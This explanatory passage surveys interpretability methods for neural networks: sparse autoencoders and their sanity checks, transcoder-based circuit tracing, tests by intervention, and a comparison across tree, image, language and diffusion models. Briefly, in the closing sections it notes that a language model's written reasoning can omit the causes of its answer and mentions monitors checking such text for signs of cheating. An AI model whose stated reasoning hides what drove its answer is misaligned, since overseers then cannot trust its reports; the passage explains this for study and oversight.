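Suppose a layer has two units and the network represents French text as (1, 0), legal text as (0, 1) and poetry as (0.7, 0.7). An English poem produces (0.7, 0.7). The autoencoder could reconstruct this as 1 × poetry, with a penalty of 1λ, or as 0.7 × French plus 0.7 × legal, with a penalty of 1.4λ. It uses poetry, which has the smaller penalty and is correct. But a French contract produces (1, 1), which the autoencoder can reconstruct equally well as French plus legal, with a penalty of 2λ, or as 1.43 × poetry, with a penalty of 1.43λ. It will therefore classify the contract as poetry.

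The features also need names. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a system that collects the words that activate a feature most strongly and asks a language model for a short label, such as "identifying JSON syntax". The label is a guess based on the strongest examples, so it may omit other things that activate the feature more weakly.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the idea of randomization to this method. They compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which random values fixed either the directions of the features or the pattern of their activity:

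| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How easily the features can be interpreted | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a property of the text from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's output by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Because the differences are small, a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts the network uses. The trained features may still be meaningful, since the language model was fully trained in both cases and even a random direction may pick up some of what it has learned. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that autoencoders can behave similarly without finding the same features, much as 3A and 5A − 2B give the same predictions with different weights.

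### Tracing a circuit

Features alone do not explain how a network gets from its input to its output. Circuit tracing tries to connect them, usually with transcoders. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the activity at one point, whereas a transcoder imitates what a whole block of the network does to its input. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Train a transcoder to imitate the feed-forward block in each layer, which processes each position in the text separately.
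2. Run one prompt through the model and record its attention pattern, which determines how information moves between positions.
3. Hold the attention pattern fixed and calculate how much each active feature adds to every later feature and to each possible next token.
4. Delete the tiny contributions and have experts interpret the rest.

With attention and the other nonlinear steps fixed, the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its total input. If that input is 5, for example, the graph might show 3 from one earlier feature, 1.5 from another and 0.5 from the rest. But the sum is exact only for the simplified copy of the model. The copy does not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, and its transcoders reproduce the original blocks imperfectly, with errors that can build up. If each of 24 transcoders independently had a 97% chance of preserving the right answer,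 the whole copy would preserve it only 48% of the time.

A graph is therefore a hypothesis, and researchers test it by intervening in the original model. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes how Hanna and Ameisen studied whether language models plan rhymes. They counted a feature as part of a plan only if it represented the rhyming word before the model wrote it and if changing the feature affected the word. A feature that met only the first condition might be a by-product that the model never uses.

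### What each method can reach

Circuit tracing began with language models but can also be applied to models that do not output text. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies it to models of individual biological cells. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to FLUX.1, a diffusion model that generates images, using transcoders that account for how far denoising has progressed. Each of its graphs is specific to one prompt, as in language models.

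| Model | Feature attribution | Written reasoning | Circuit tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees that output a risk | One set of contributions per forecast | None | Not applicable, because it has no layers of units |
| Image classifier | One heat map per label | None | Possible in principle |
| Language model | One set of contributions per token | Yes, but it can omit causes | One graph per prompt and predicted token |
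| Image diffusion model | Many pixels and steps to explain | None | One graph per prompt, with features that depend on the step |

Attribution is easiest to use when a model outputs one number. A language model's next-token probability is one number, so the same methods apply, but a 300-token answer contains 300 such predictions, each of which depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Attribution can show that the word "professor" raised the probability of "D", but explaining how an argument developed over several paragraphs requires a separate method.

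Written reasoning can cover a whole argument, and people can read it without special tools. Language models can also produce it for predictive tasks. Jang and colleagues, for example, trained one to write out the evidence for survival and for death before giving a risk estimate. An ordinary risk model produces no written reasoning that could mislead people, but this also leaves a monitor with no text to check for signs of cheating.

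Changing an input and running the model again is a test that works for every model in the table and does not require an explanation. For example, a hospital can change a patient's recorded age to see whether it affected a forecast, just as researchers add or remove a planted hint. If the model samples its answers, the hospital has to run both versions many times to separate the effect of age from chance. The test shows whether the input mattered in that case, but not how the model used it.
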